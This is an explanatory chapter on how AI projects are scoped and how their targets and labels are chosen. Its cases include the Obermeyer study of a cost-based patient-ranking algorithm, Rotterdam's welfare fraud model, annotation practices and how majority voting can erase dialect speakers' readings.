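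Kawakami and colleagues found that most tools for responsible AI are designed on the assumption that someone has already decided to build the system. They worked with 32 people from American public agencies and community advocacy groups to write a guidebook of 132 questions to discuss before making that decision. For one question, staff imagine that the tool does its job perfectly and consider what problems this might create elsewhere. Eleven of the 32 were community advocates, but the guidebook is for discussions among an agency's own employees, so the people affected helped write the questions but will not usually take part in the discussions. The agencies had not yet tried the guidebook when Kawakami and colleagues published it.

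In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested a much shorter exercise with 15 professionals in four teams, who pretended to work for an education company. Each team compared six proposals in a 90-minute session. A card for each proposal listed who would pay for the system, who would use it, who would run it and who else it would affect. A card for CarCorp would list the dealers as both payers and users, and the borrowers separately. Participants rated each proposal on 15 points, including value to users, data quality, cost and harm, then agreed as a team where to place it on a chart of risk against benefit.

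All four teams judged two proposed systems, one for grading teachers and one for detecting cheating in exams, to be high-risk and low-benefit. They agreed quickly about risks but argued over benefits, often asking, "but benefits for whom?" This was a role-play with no money at stake, and Jung and colleagues had deliberately included some risky proposals. In their real jobs, most participants had no say in which new products their organisations made. The few who did said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision.

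Chappidi and Singh point out that deciding not to build a system can also be a mistake, because a well-designed system may fail for lack of money and its benefits are then lost. A fair assessment compares the proposed system with current practice and with the other options. For pretrial risk scores, Selbst and colleagues would include comparisons with judges' existing practice and with policies that make a score unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default. Better engineering also cannot resolve every objection. In Amsterdam, for example, a council representing welfare recipients objected to the purpose of a fraud detection project.

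### The case for a narrow project

Every project needs a boundary, and there are good reasons to keep it tight, since a model is useful because it leaves things out. Selbst and colleagues accept that a team would lose the benefits of simplifying if it tried to include every person and institution around a system, and Passi and Barocas say that any translation of a goal into a data problem is partial. Saying that a project omits something is therefore not much of a criticism by itself.

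Wide discussion also takes time. In early trials of Jung and colleagues' exercise, a team could spend an hour on a single proposal, and participants from start-ups said they often had only a few days to produce a first working version. Delay can hurt the people a project is meant to help. If the public defender's office in California had waited until it could also provide transport and childcare, more of its clients would have gone to jail in the meantime.

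Assigning responsibility is a harder problem. A team that builds only a risk score can answer for the score's error rate. Once the project also covers what judges do with the score, developers and judges can blame each other for a bad result. Similarly, CarCorp did not set the terms of dealers' loans and could reasonably say that dealers and regulators were responsible for them.

These are strong arguments for building something small, but they do not justify looking only at what the team builds. Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, which for a risk score could be the model and the judge's response to it. The team can leave out everything else if it lists the main omissions and names someone outside the project to deal with each. CarCorp could have noted in a sentence that it was not checking whether borrowers could afford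 their loans, which would at least have given a manager the chance to object.

### Questions for a project brief

Executives, lawyers and marketing staff often make the decisions at this stage, according to *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025). It recommends documenting those decisions because they affect all the later work. A reviewer can ask for written answers to the following questions, most of which draw on recent review tools.

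- What evidence is there that the problem exists, and would the people affected describe it in the same way? Kawakami and colleagues' guidebook covers both points.
- Who will pay for the system, who will use it and who else will it affect? Which of them did the team consult, and what did it change as a result? *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has interview questions for leaders about whom they consulted and how they took those opinions into account.
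- What could the organisation do without AI, and why is AI better? In the scoring guide in *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* (2025), a proposal cannot get the top mark for its choice of problem unless it gives an adequate reason for using AI.
- How have the project's goals changed since it began? This comes from *Impact Matters!* (2026), an audit method for AI projects. The reviewer should also ask what prompted each change and who was in the room.
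- What has the team left out, and who is responsible for it?
- What result would make the team stop, and what would have to change before it started again?

A team may have settled on its question too early if the brief names a dataset or a type of model before it describes the problem, or lists only other algorithms as alternatives. The brief may also measure success purely by accuracy, so that nobody would notice if the system predicted the wrong thing well. Another sign is a goal that keeps its name while its meaning changes, as "quality" did at CarCorp. To check, the reviewer can ask several team members separately to describe a case in which the system would give the right answer and the project would still have failed. If they cannot think of one, they have probably stopped distinguishing the goal from what they measure.

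## Choosing what the system predicts

Once a team has agreed on a goal, someone has to choose the target variable, the quantity the model will learn to predict. Goals can rarely be measured directly. A hospital may want to help the patients who need it most, but its database has no column for need, so the team picks a proxy, something measurable that stands in for need.

After that, the goal itself drops out of the calculation. In one common training method, the computer adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as it can:

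average of (target − prediction)²

If the target is each patient's medical bill for the next year, the model improves only by predicting bills more accurately. This proxy also makes $20,000 of planned surgery count the same as $20,000 of emergency treatment for neglected diabetes, and makes a very ill person who rarely sees a doctor count for very little. The system applies these priorities to every patient even if nobody on the team agrees with them.

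### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

American health systems have used this target to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which the civil liberties group NYCLU identifies as Impact Pro. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

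Ideally, the software would find the patients the programme would help most. This is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the help. Health systems therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the developers used future cost to represent need. As in CarCorp's chain of proxies, each substitution made the problem easier to solve but less closely matched to the original goal.

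Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually, they could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as what later happened to the patients. The inputs came from insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

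Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores, so the gap does not depend on how doctors record diagnoses.

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including difficulties with transport, work or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors, but their data cannot show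 how much each contributed.

In an invented example, Anna and Bea each have four equally serious chronic conditions. Anna lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, so her care costs $3,000 per condition. Bea cannot easily leave work for appointments, and her care costs $2,400 per condition. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives Anna a score of $12,000 and Bea a score of $9,600. If the threshold is $10,000, only Anna gets a place. Bea would need a fifth condition to match Anna's score, which would make her 1.25 times as ill as Anna. That is close to the hospital's ratio of 4.8 to 3.8. The model can produce this difference without using race as an input, because Bea's lower past bills are enough to predict her lower cost.

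### Why an ordinary test finds nothing wrong

Teams usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the labels for cases they kept out of its training. In the example, both predictions come true. The test labels are medical bills, just like the training labels, so they share the proxy's error and the test cannot reveal it. With more data or a better model, the system would only predict the unequal bills more accurately.

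The hospital's figures show the same thing. At the middle of the range of scores, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A score that corresponds to the same average outcome in each group is calibrated across the groups, which we can write as:

average Y for Black patients with score R = average Y for white patients with score R

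When Y is cost, this roughly holds, and the algorithm looks fair. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, it fails badly.

Many standard fairness measures have this weakness. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source package for testing models, defines one such measure, equalized odds, by comparing predictions for people who have the same "true label". But the team supplies that label. If it records whether someone was among the costliest patients, the test checks whether the model identifies costly Black patients as often as costly white ones. When the model passes over ill patients who cost little, the test counts that as correct.

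Comparing selection rates avoids the label but would have been even more misleading here. Black patients were sicker, and the algorithm selected too few of them. But they made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so a reviewer might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. Obermeyer and colleagues could see that too few were selected only because they had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the bills.

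### What happens when the target changes

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Here, "avoidable costs" means the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
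|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

*Results for three targets, from Obermeyer and colleagues.*

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending, so a hospital that cared only about its largest bills would have a reason to keep predicting cost.

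Two more dramatic figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation with the original algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but retraining a model to predict illness would not necessarily have the same effect.

Optum, the manufacturer, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a 2019 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It said that cost was only one of many factors meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. But doctors seem to have corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores, at the rates doctors enrolled them, would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically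 significant in the study's test. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness from each band would have given 26.9%.

The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the company and the researchers had not yet put such improvements into the product, but hoped to do so in a future version. Illness is a better target than cost for this purpose, but recorded illness is still a proxy, because a patient who never sees a doctor will have few chronic conditions on record. The 84% reduction has the same limitation, since it was measured by counting those conditions.

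Choosing cost made some sense because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, argue that health systems had put saving money ahead of reducing inequality when they chose suppliers. That would explain why cost became the accepted standard, but one of the two documents they quote is from Britain's National Health Service, which is weak evidence about American buyers.

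New York's financial services and health departments wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in 2019, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database. A growing number of medical specialties have since stopped using race in their clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Removing race would not have helped with the cost algorithm, which already left it out.

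Removing race can backfire when the other inputs are less reliable for some groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a risk model that uses family history, which patients' records capture less completely for some racial groups than for others. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66.1% of the half it ranked as higher-risk, compared with 74.4% for the version with race.

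Other researchers are changing the target. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays private insurers according to how much it expects their members to cost. A formula fitted to past spending would preserve low spending on people who have had poor access to care. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) therefore develop formulas that aim for what they call fair spending targets.

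It is hard to tell how many hospitals still rank patients by predicted cost. In November 2026, Runquist warned in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were building ways to detect inequity, while federal requirements were narrowing. Runquist offers a checklist for hospitals to use before buying a tool, which is probably the best time to ask what the tool predicts.

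### How data scientists settle on a target

Cost was at least a common choice in the industry, but in many projects a data scientist has to work out a target from whatever data the organisation already has. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had done this. They also gave each a practice task, such as choosing a target for a model that finds students at academic risk.

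The interviewees weighed five criteria when choosing a target: validity (whether it measures what they mean it to), predictive performance (how accurately a model can predict it), simplicity, the resources needed, and portability (how easily another institution could use it). When a target failed on one of these, they changed it in one of five ways.

| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
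|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from earlier work | Predicting whether university applicants will average above 3.0, because other teams had |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measuring "work ethic" by comparing students' grades with their test scores |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems instead of heart problems in diabetes patients |
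| Bridging | Uses a cheap measure and checks it against a scarce, better one | Estimating reading ability from an early online lesson, then checking it against the available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition | Revising the definition of an animal disease with a vet 20 to 30 times |

*The five strategies, from Guerdan and colleagues.*

One data scientist switched from predicting heart problems to predicting kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. The available blood measurements predicted kidney problems much better, but partly because they were closely related to how the team defined those problems. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but said it would have been a greater concern in a clinic.

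The "work ethic" measure shows how a target can take on a moral meaning. It labeled students as having a poor work ethic if their grades were lower than their test scores predicted. The data scientist found some support for this label, because these students were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched who later stayed in college and graduated. But a student with a night job or a sick parent might also get lower grades, copy homework and drop out. The measure cannot distinguish that student from a lazy one, much as the cost target could not distinguish a healthy patient from one who had trouble getting care.

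Guerdan and colleagues found that practitioners were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One would proceed with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Validity was easier to compromise because no single number measures it. In several projects, practitioners accepted a less valid target to get better predictions or a simpler model. Guerdan and colleagues call this gradual lowering of requirements "standard erosion".

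High accuracy can also hide the fact that the labels cover only some of the people the model will be used on. One interviewee built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The held-out cases came from the same tested patients, so accuracy on them did not measure how well the model would work on the rest. The interviewee could not find a way around this problem and stopped the project.

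Critics from the social sciences would prefer teams to define the concept they want to measure, design a measure and only then collect data. Some also want teams to fix the target before training any model. Guerdan and colleagues reply that most data scientists have to use data that someone else collected for another purpose, and often discover what is wrong with a target only by working with it. For example, one team's essay-marking model did well on the field's standard measure but almost never gave the top mark. The team learned how much this mattered from students who submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get a perfect score.

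Guerdan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum standard for each criterion instead of fixing the target in advance. The team could then change the target freely but would have to stop if no version met all the standards. This sensible compromise keeps the critics' most useful demand, that the team decide what is good enough before seeing the results.

Their reply is more convincing about what teams can manage than about whether the resulting targets are valid, which the interviews could not independently check. The data scientist who used the early reading lesson said that, with unlimited data, the team would have collected everyone's test scores. Collecting better data may be worth the expense when a wrong score could deprive someone of medical care. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and many were very experienced, so less experienced teams may make cruder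 choices.

### How far other design choices move the result

Even after a team has chosen what a model predicts, it makes many smaller choices that can change how fair the model looks. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured this with a multiverse analysis, in which researchers try every combination of a set of choices instead of reporting only one. Their models used American census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance.

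They varied nine design choices, including which facts to use, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to train and where to set the cut-off, which produced 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they compared how often the model correctly identified insured people in each racial group and how often it wrongly marked uninsured people as insured. The larger of the two gaps between groups was the model's unfairness score, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

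The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to how well the models performed, so a team could often find a fairer model without losing much accuracy. The most influential choice was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which most data scientists would probably treat as routine. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in scores. The effect of the cut-off also depended heavily on how the researchers had divided the data, so testing one choice at a time could miss the problem.

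Simson and colleagues then evaluated the same models in different ways. They could compare all racial groups separately or compare only the majority with everyone else, leave some groups out, or test on part of the population, such as one city. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score varied by at least 0.9 across 28 such evaluations. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it, which Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

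Not all of these choices are defensible, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out minority groups. Some of the extreme scores may also be noise, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%. The study shows that such choices can matter a great deal, but it covers only one prediction task, and different choices may matter most in others.

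A reviewer can still use the method. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the most important choices, and evaluating one finished model in several ways takes little computation. The reviewer should ask for all the results and the number of people in each group. But none of this would have exposed the cost algorithm's fault, because every combination would have used the same labels.

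### Checking a proxy

A reviewer can start to find out whom a proxy measures badly by listing what might change the proxy without changing the thing it stands for. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a patient might spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff, not because they were very ill. The reviewer can then ask whether any group is more likely to have long stays for those reasons.

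The most direct way to test a proxy is to take people who are equal on a better measure and compare their proxy values by group. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared the costs of equally ill patients. If the better measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, a sample may be enough, but it should include people whom the existing system overlooks, such as patients whose doctors never ordered a test.

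The reviewer should also ask which other targets the team tried and why it rejected them. If a target was harder to predict, that is a reason to doubt that the project is feasible, but it does not make the remaining target more valid. If the team tried no others, it can often do so by changing only the labels and keeping the same inputs and training method. The study *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) offers a way to compare targets in advance by measuring how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed clearly between Black and white patients when the target was total cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a good result for high-risk patients does not show that the target is suitable for everyone.

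Finally, the team should rank the same people under each target and compare who would get a place. Suppose there are 100 places and 60 people qualify under both cost and illness. Who gets the other 40 places depends on which target the team chooses. A doctor could read a sample of records from people on only one list and judge who needs the help more, ideally without knowing which list they came from. If the lists nearly match, including within each group, the team can reasonably use the simpler target. If they differ, whoever is responsible for the programme should choose between them and record why, because a data scientist cannot tell from accuracy scores whether the programme is for the sickest patients or the most expensive ones.

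## Defining categories and labelling people and cases

Besides the target, a dataset has columns that describe people, and someone has to name each column, choose the answers it allows and decide who fills it in. A welfare office that thinks language matters could record whether a client passed a Dutch course, how long the client has been required to learn Dutch, or what a caseworker thinks of the client's Dutch. The same client might look good in one of these fields and bad in another. Once a field exists, staff fill it in for everyone, and people working on later projects can reuse it without asking why it was added.

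Sometimes a data field is openly based on an idea about a group. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that from 2013 to 2020 the Dutch tax authority ran a fraud-signalling system with entries for a person's "non-Western appearance" and for donations to mosques. The paper's main case, a welfare fraud model in Rotterdam, is closer to what a reviewer will usually meet, because most of its fields looked much more ordinary.

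### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 Rotterdam took a data-driven approach to managing benefits and hired the consulting firm Accenture to build a system for finding people claiming welfare unlawfully. Kersing explains in *The Digital Welfare State*, a thesis on Rotterdam, that supporters of such projects in Dutch government expected data to remove the biases of individual caseworkers. Accenture trained the model on known fraud cases. The model used 315 variables to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the 10% with the highest scores.

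Several of the variables were caseworkers' impressions, taken from recipients' files. One described how well a person coped with pressure and setbacks, and another concerned the person's availability for appointments. Another variable, perseverance, presumably came from a caseworker too. Data was supposed to replace these personal judgements, but the model reused them as numbers that didn't show which caseworker had made them or how long the caseworker had spoken with the person.

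Van Schie and colleagues picked out 14 variables they considered relevant to gender, ethnicity, health and family life. The table lists ten of them.

| Variable | Rank out of 315 | Relative importance | Removed in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 100.00 | No |
| Days under a language requirement | 11 | 15.15 | Yes |
| Days excused from job applications for medical reasons | 13 | 13.82 | Yes |
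| Length of current relationship | 14 | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 16 | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 17 | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 19 | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 28 | 7.33 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 49 | 3.84 | Yes |
| Being married | 105 | 1.10 | No |

*Selected variables in the Rotterdam model, from van Schie and colleagues.*

Relative importance normally measures how much a variable contributes to a model's scores, compared with the top variable, but not whether it raises or lowers them. The list alone therefore cannot show that having more children made someone look riskier. That evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the model and ran it on anonymised data. Van Schie and colleagues report that, in these tests, a mother who was not Dutch and was struggling for money had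 one of the highest-risk profiles, and her score was higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

Almost none of the variables had a direct causal link to fraud. Van Schie and colleagues note that the model had no data on how much welfare people received, how long they received it, or whether they met its conditions. Some variables that raised the score recorded legitimate reasons for missing an appointment or a job opportunity, such as illness or caring for a relative.

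The training cases were another problem, because a city only knows about the fraud it has found. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 recipients, and 50 people in each group are breaking the rules. If investigators check 400 people at random in one group and 100 in the other, they will find about 20 cases in the first and five in the second. A model that treats everyone else as honest will learn that the first group is four times as risky. The team could avoid this error by training only on people investigators had checked, but that works only if the investigators chose them at random within each group. Van Schie and colleagues do not say which approach Accenture took. They argue that nobody can tell how far the model describes people who commit fraud and how far it describes people the city used to suspect.

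Lighthouse's journalists read the city's internal audit documents as showing that the system was "little better than random sampling" at finding fraud. Random sampling of 10% of recipients would find about 10% of the fraud.

It is less clear why the city stopped using the model. The abstract of van Schie and colleagues' chapter says that Rotterdam discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation, but their table of Dutch systems lists it as in use only from 2018 to 2021. Lighthouse published its test of the model in March 2023, too late to explain a stop in 2021. The chapter also mentions an internal investigation by the city. The list of variables comes from an August 2021 letter by Richard Moti, the alderman for work and income. He wrote it to follow up recommendations about the model, so the city was already responding to criticism by then. None of this establishes whether the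 city stopped because of bias, poor accuracy or bad publicity.

The changes that Moti listed show how hard it is to remove an idea from a system by deleting a column. The city removed sex but kept the mother's age at first childbirth. By that definition, only mothers have a value, so the model could still infer that many of the people it scored were women. Similarly, Dutch police removed the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background from a system for predicting where crime will happen before its national launch in 2017. But the system still learned from past crime reports, which partly reflected where officers had chosen to look.

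### Tracing the fields back to older ideas about welfare

Van Schie and colleagues think the city could have spotted the problem before using the model. Their method combines a genealogy, here meaning a history of how certain norms became part of an institution, with a category analysis, which examines the norms underlying a set of categories.

The genealogy is based on existing histories of Dutch welfare. Welfare states were originally designed around a family with a male breadwinner, and officials judged mothers by their moral behaviour. In the 1970s the Dutch government paid for research on Surinamese and Antillean families that linked Black family life, single motherhood and reliance on welfare. The historian Chelsea Schields argues that these ideas stayed in Dutch policy as claims about culture. From the late 1970s, governments increasingly made benefits depend on a person's efforts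 to find work, and portrayed those who fell short as possible cheats. After 2001, public debate contrasted the hard-working, emancipated Dutch citizen with the migrant who had failed to integrate.

Van Schie and colleagues then read the list of variables with this history in mind. Many fields fit it closely, including those on language courses, past partners, number of children and days excused from looking for work. They argue that, together, these fields describe a woman with a migration background who became a mother young and has more children than average. They attribute this to values shared across the organisation and the wider culture, not to the prejudices of particular officials or programmers.

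The method needs only a list of fields and some knowledge of the institution's past, so a team can use it before there are any results to test. But a resemblance between old norms and new fields does not prove that the norms caused the fields. A welfare office has ordinary reasons to record partners and children, since household circumstances can affect what someone is entitled to. Accenture may have taken every field in the files and used a computer to find patterns. In that case, the history might explain why caseworkers recorded hobbies and perseverance, or whom they investigated, but not why Accenture chose those variables.

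Hindsight is also a problem, because Van Schie and colleagues already knew who scored high when they selected 14 of the 315 variables. Their selection includes seven of the 20 most important variables, and they do not discuss the other 13. To find out whether the method can predict discrimination, researchers would have to apply it to several systems, including some fair ones, without knowing the results. To establish cause in Rotterdam, they would need design documents or interviews showing why the team kept each field. The category analysis is better used to decide what to test. For example, a city with a history of suspecting single mothers should compare their scores with other people's before it launches a system.

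### Clients' instructions and annotators' judgement

Many systems learn from labels that people attach to data specifically for training. A manager writes instructions, and annotators apply them to thousands of photographs, posts or documents. Raters who compare chatbot answers do a similar job.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied who decides what such labels mean. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, relied on about 60 freelancers who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews at both companies and elsewhere, including with managers of larger annotation firms and staff at a Berlin company that buys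 labelled images.

In one of the Sofia projects, a client wanted labels for faces in what looked like private phone photographs. Annotators had to mark each person as male or female and put them in an age group, with "old" starting at 65. For ethnicity they could choose Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. About 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no separate category for people like them. Yet none of the annotators questioned the labels. When a researcher said it would be hard to tell whether someone was over 65, the annotator managing the project zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The firm's founder said that when in doubt, they would ask the client and usually obey.

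Even when the client gave no categories, annotators tried to guess what it wanted. The Buenos Aires company was competing for a contract to count vehicles at a petrol station, and its team had to invent the classes. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then argued about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own class. Several worried about not knowing the client's expectations. One recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

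Miceli and colleagues conclude that labels mostly reflect the interests of whoever is paying, and that annotators come to see the client's categories as self-evident. The second conclusion is less certain for Sofia, where many annotators spoke limited English and the researchers had to simplify their questions. People who depend on a firm for work may also not criticise its clients to a visitor. The researchers chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. They object to standards that serve only profit, but do not regard standard instructions as harmful in themselves. Annotators found the work easier with clear guidance and fewer classes.

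Other researchers put more weight on the workers. They use "positionality" to mean how a person's social background, experience and role affect what they notice and how they interpret it. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) study how tech workers shape identity concepts, such as gender and race, in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. According to the summary of their findings in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025), the groups workers identify with, their job and their standing in the team and the company affect what they recognise as bias and how they try to deal with it. One example is the developer who found it jarring to see white virtual hands in place of her own. She noticed the problem because of who she was, but her position on the team gave her little power to fix it.

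In *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed people who collect and annotate images, both freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies. These workers' own perspectives on identity influenced which images they chose and how they labelled them. When the client's instructions did not address this, the datasets could end up with social biases.

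The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. In the Sofia project, the client decided that old age starts at 65 and that there are seven ethnicities, and the annotators decided who looked 65 and who looked Latino. Tighter instructions would reduce the differences between annotators, but neither they nor a more varied group of annotators would change the client's list of categories, from which every annotator has to choose. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, examined how image databases define race and gender. Miceli and colleagues cite it for the finding that databases generally present these categories as indisputable.

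A reviewer should therefore ask for the instructions as well as the labels. Miceli and colleagues suggest that a dataset's documentation should record whose product the labels serve, whose reasoning is behind the categories and who settled disagreements. The client should write down much of this, because annotators often don't know what the data is for.

### How a majority vote erases a reading

Teams often give the same item to several annotators and keep the majority's answer. In an invented example, five annotators judge whether three posts are offensive. Two of the five grew up speaking a dialect the other three seldom hear.

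| Post | Two dialect speakers | Three other annotators | Majority label | Share who say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly teasing in the dialect | Fine | Offensive | Offensive | 60% |
| Open threat | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive | 100% |
| Coded insult to dialect speakers | Offensive | Fine | Fine | 40% |

The dialect speakers understand the teasing and the insult best, but the rest of the panel outvotes them on both. The final dataset gives the teasing the same label as the threat. A model that learns to flag the teasing and ignore the insult will get full marks on a test labelled the same way.

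More annotators would make this worse. Suppose that 20% of the available annotators speak the dialect and the team picks five at random. The chance that at least three of them are speakers is:

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

So the speakers' reading would win about 6% of the time, and only about 0.4% of the time with 15 annotators. Adding votes works well for correcting random slips, such as a tired annotator pressing the wrong key, because slips tend to cancel out, but it cannot correct a misunderstanding that most of the annotators share.

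Research on African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, suggests that something like this happened in real datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the main findings. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or were written by people who identified themselves as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in models they trained on five Twitter datasets.

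In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black remarks toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Unfamiliar words therefore cannot fully explain the dialect findings.

These results come from datasets and classifiers that are several years old, so the figure of up to twice as likely should not be applied to a 2026 system. Companies can now use general language models to moderate posts or label training data, which might have reduced the bias or introduced it by another route. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. In some of them, language models consistently underestimated subtle hostility towards disabled people that members of the community had flagged, and small changes in how a prompt was formatted could change what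 an automated moderator did. These findings are evidence of related weaknesses, but they don't measure dialect bias in current products.

Anyone responsible for a current system can measure its dialect bias directly. They can write the same messages in African American English and standard American English, have speakers of both check that the meanings match, and compare how often the system flags each version. They should repeat the test whenever they change the model or its instructions, because results can change with the prompt.

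### Keeping disagreement in the data

One remedy is to store all the votes and train the model to predict the share of annotators who would object. In the example, a system that removes only posts above 70% would then remove the threat and leave the teasing, but it would also leave the coded insult. The 40% who objected to the insult were the only annotators who understood it, and two careless mistakes would have produced the same share.

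A team can instead model annotators separately to predict how each person or group would respond. In jury learning, a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary panel and the model predicts its verdict. A panel of three dialect speakers and two others would reverse the labels for the teasing and the insult but not for the threat. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions in one study. The choice of panel therefore made no difference for most posts, and a team with little money could concentrate on the posts where it did.

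A team still has to choose the jury by deciding whose judgement is relevant to which question, and it has to give its reasons. Munir and colleagues regard disagreement as a valuable signal and criticise methods that treat it as error, but Sap's second study shows why a team cannot act on every dissenting view. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with anti-Black abuse may also be outvoted, and few people would want a moderation system to preserve that view. People who are targeted by a remark or speak the dialect have knowledge that others lack. But one dialect speaker cannot represent all the others, and Munir and colleagues warn against using age, gender or race as a stand-in for experience.

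Discussion can help when voting does not. In one study that Munir and colleagues cite, disagreement over hate speech in a conflict zone reached 71%, and local experts had to discuss the context to resolve it. In the example, one dialect speaker could have explained the joke. Discussion takes much longer than voting, however, and a confident or senior member may dominate the group.

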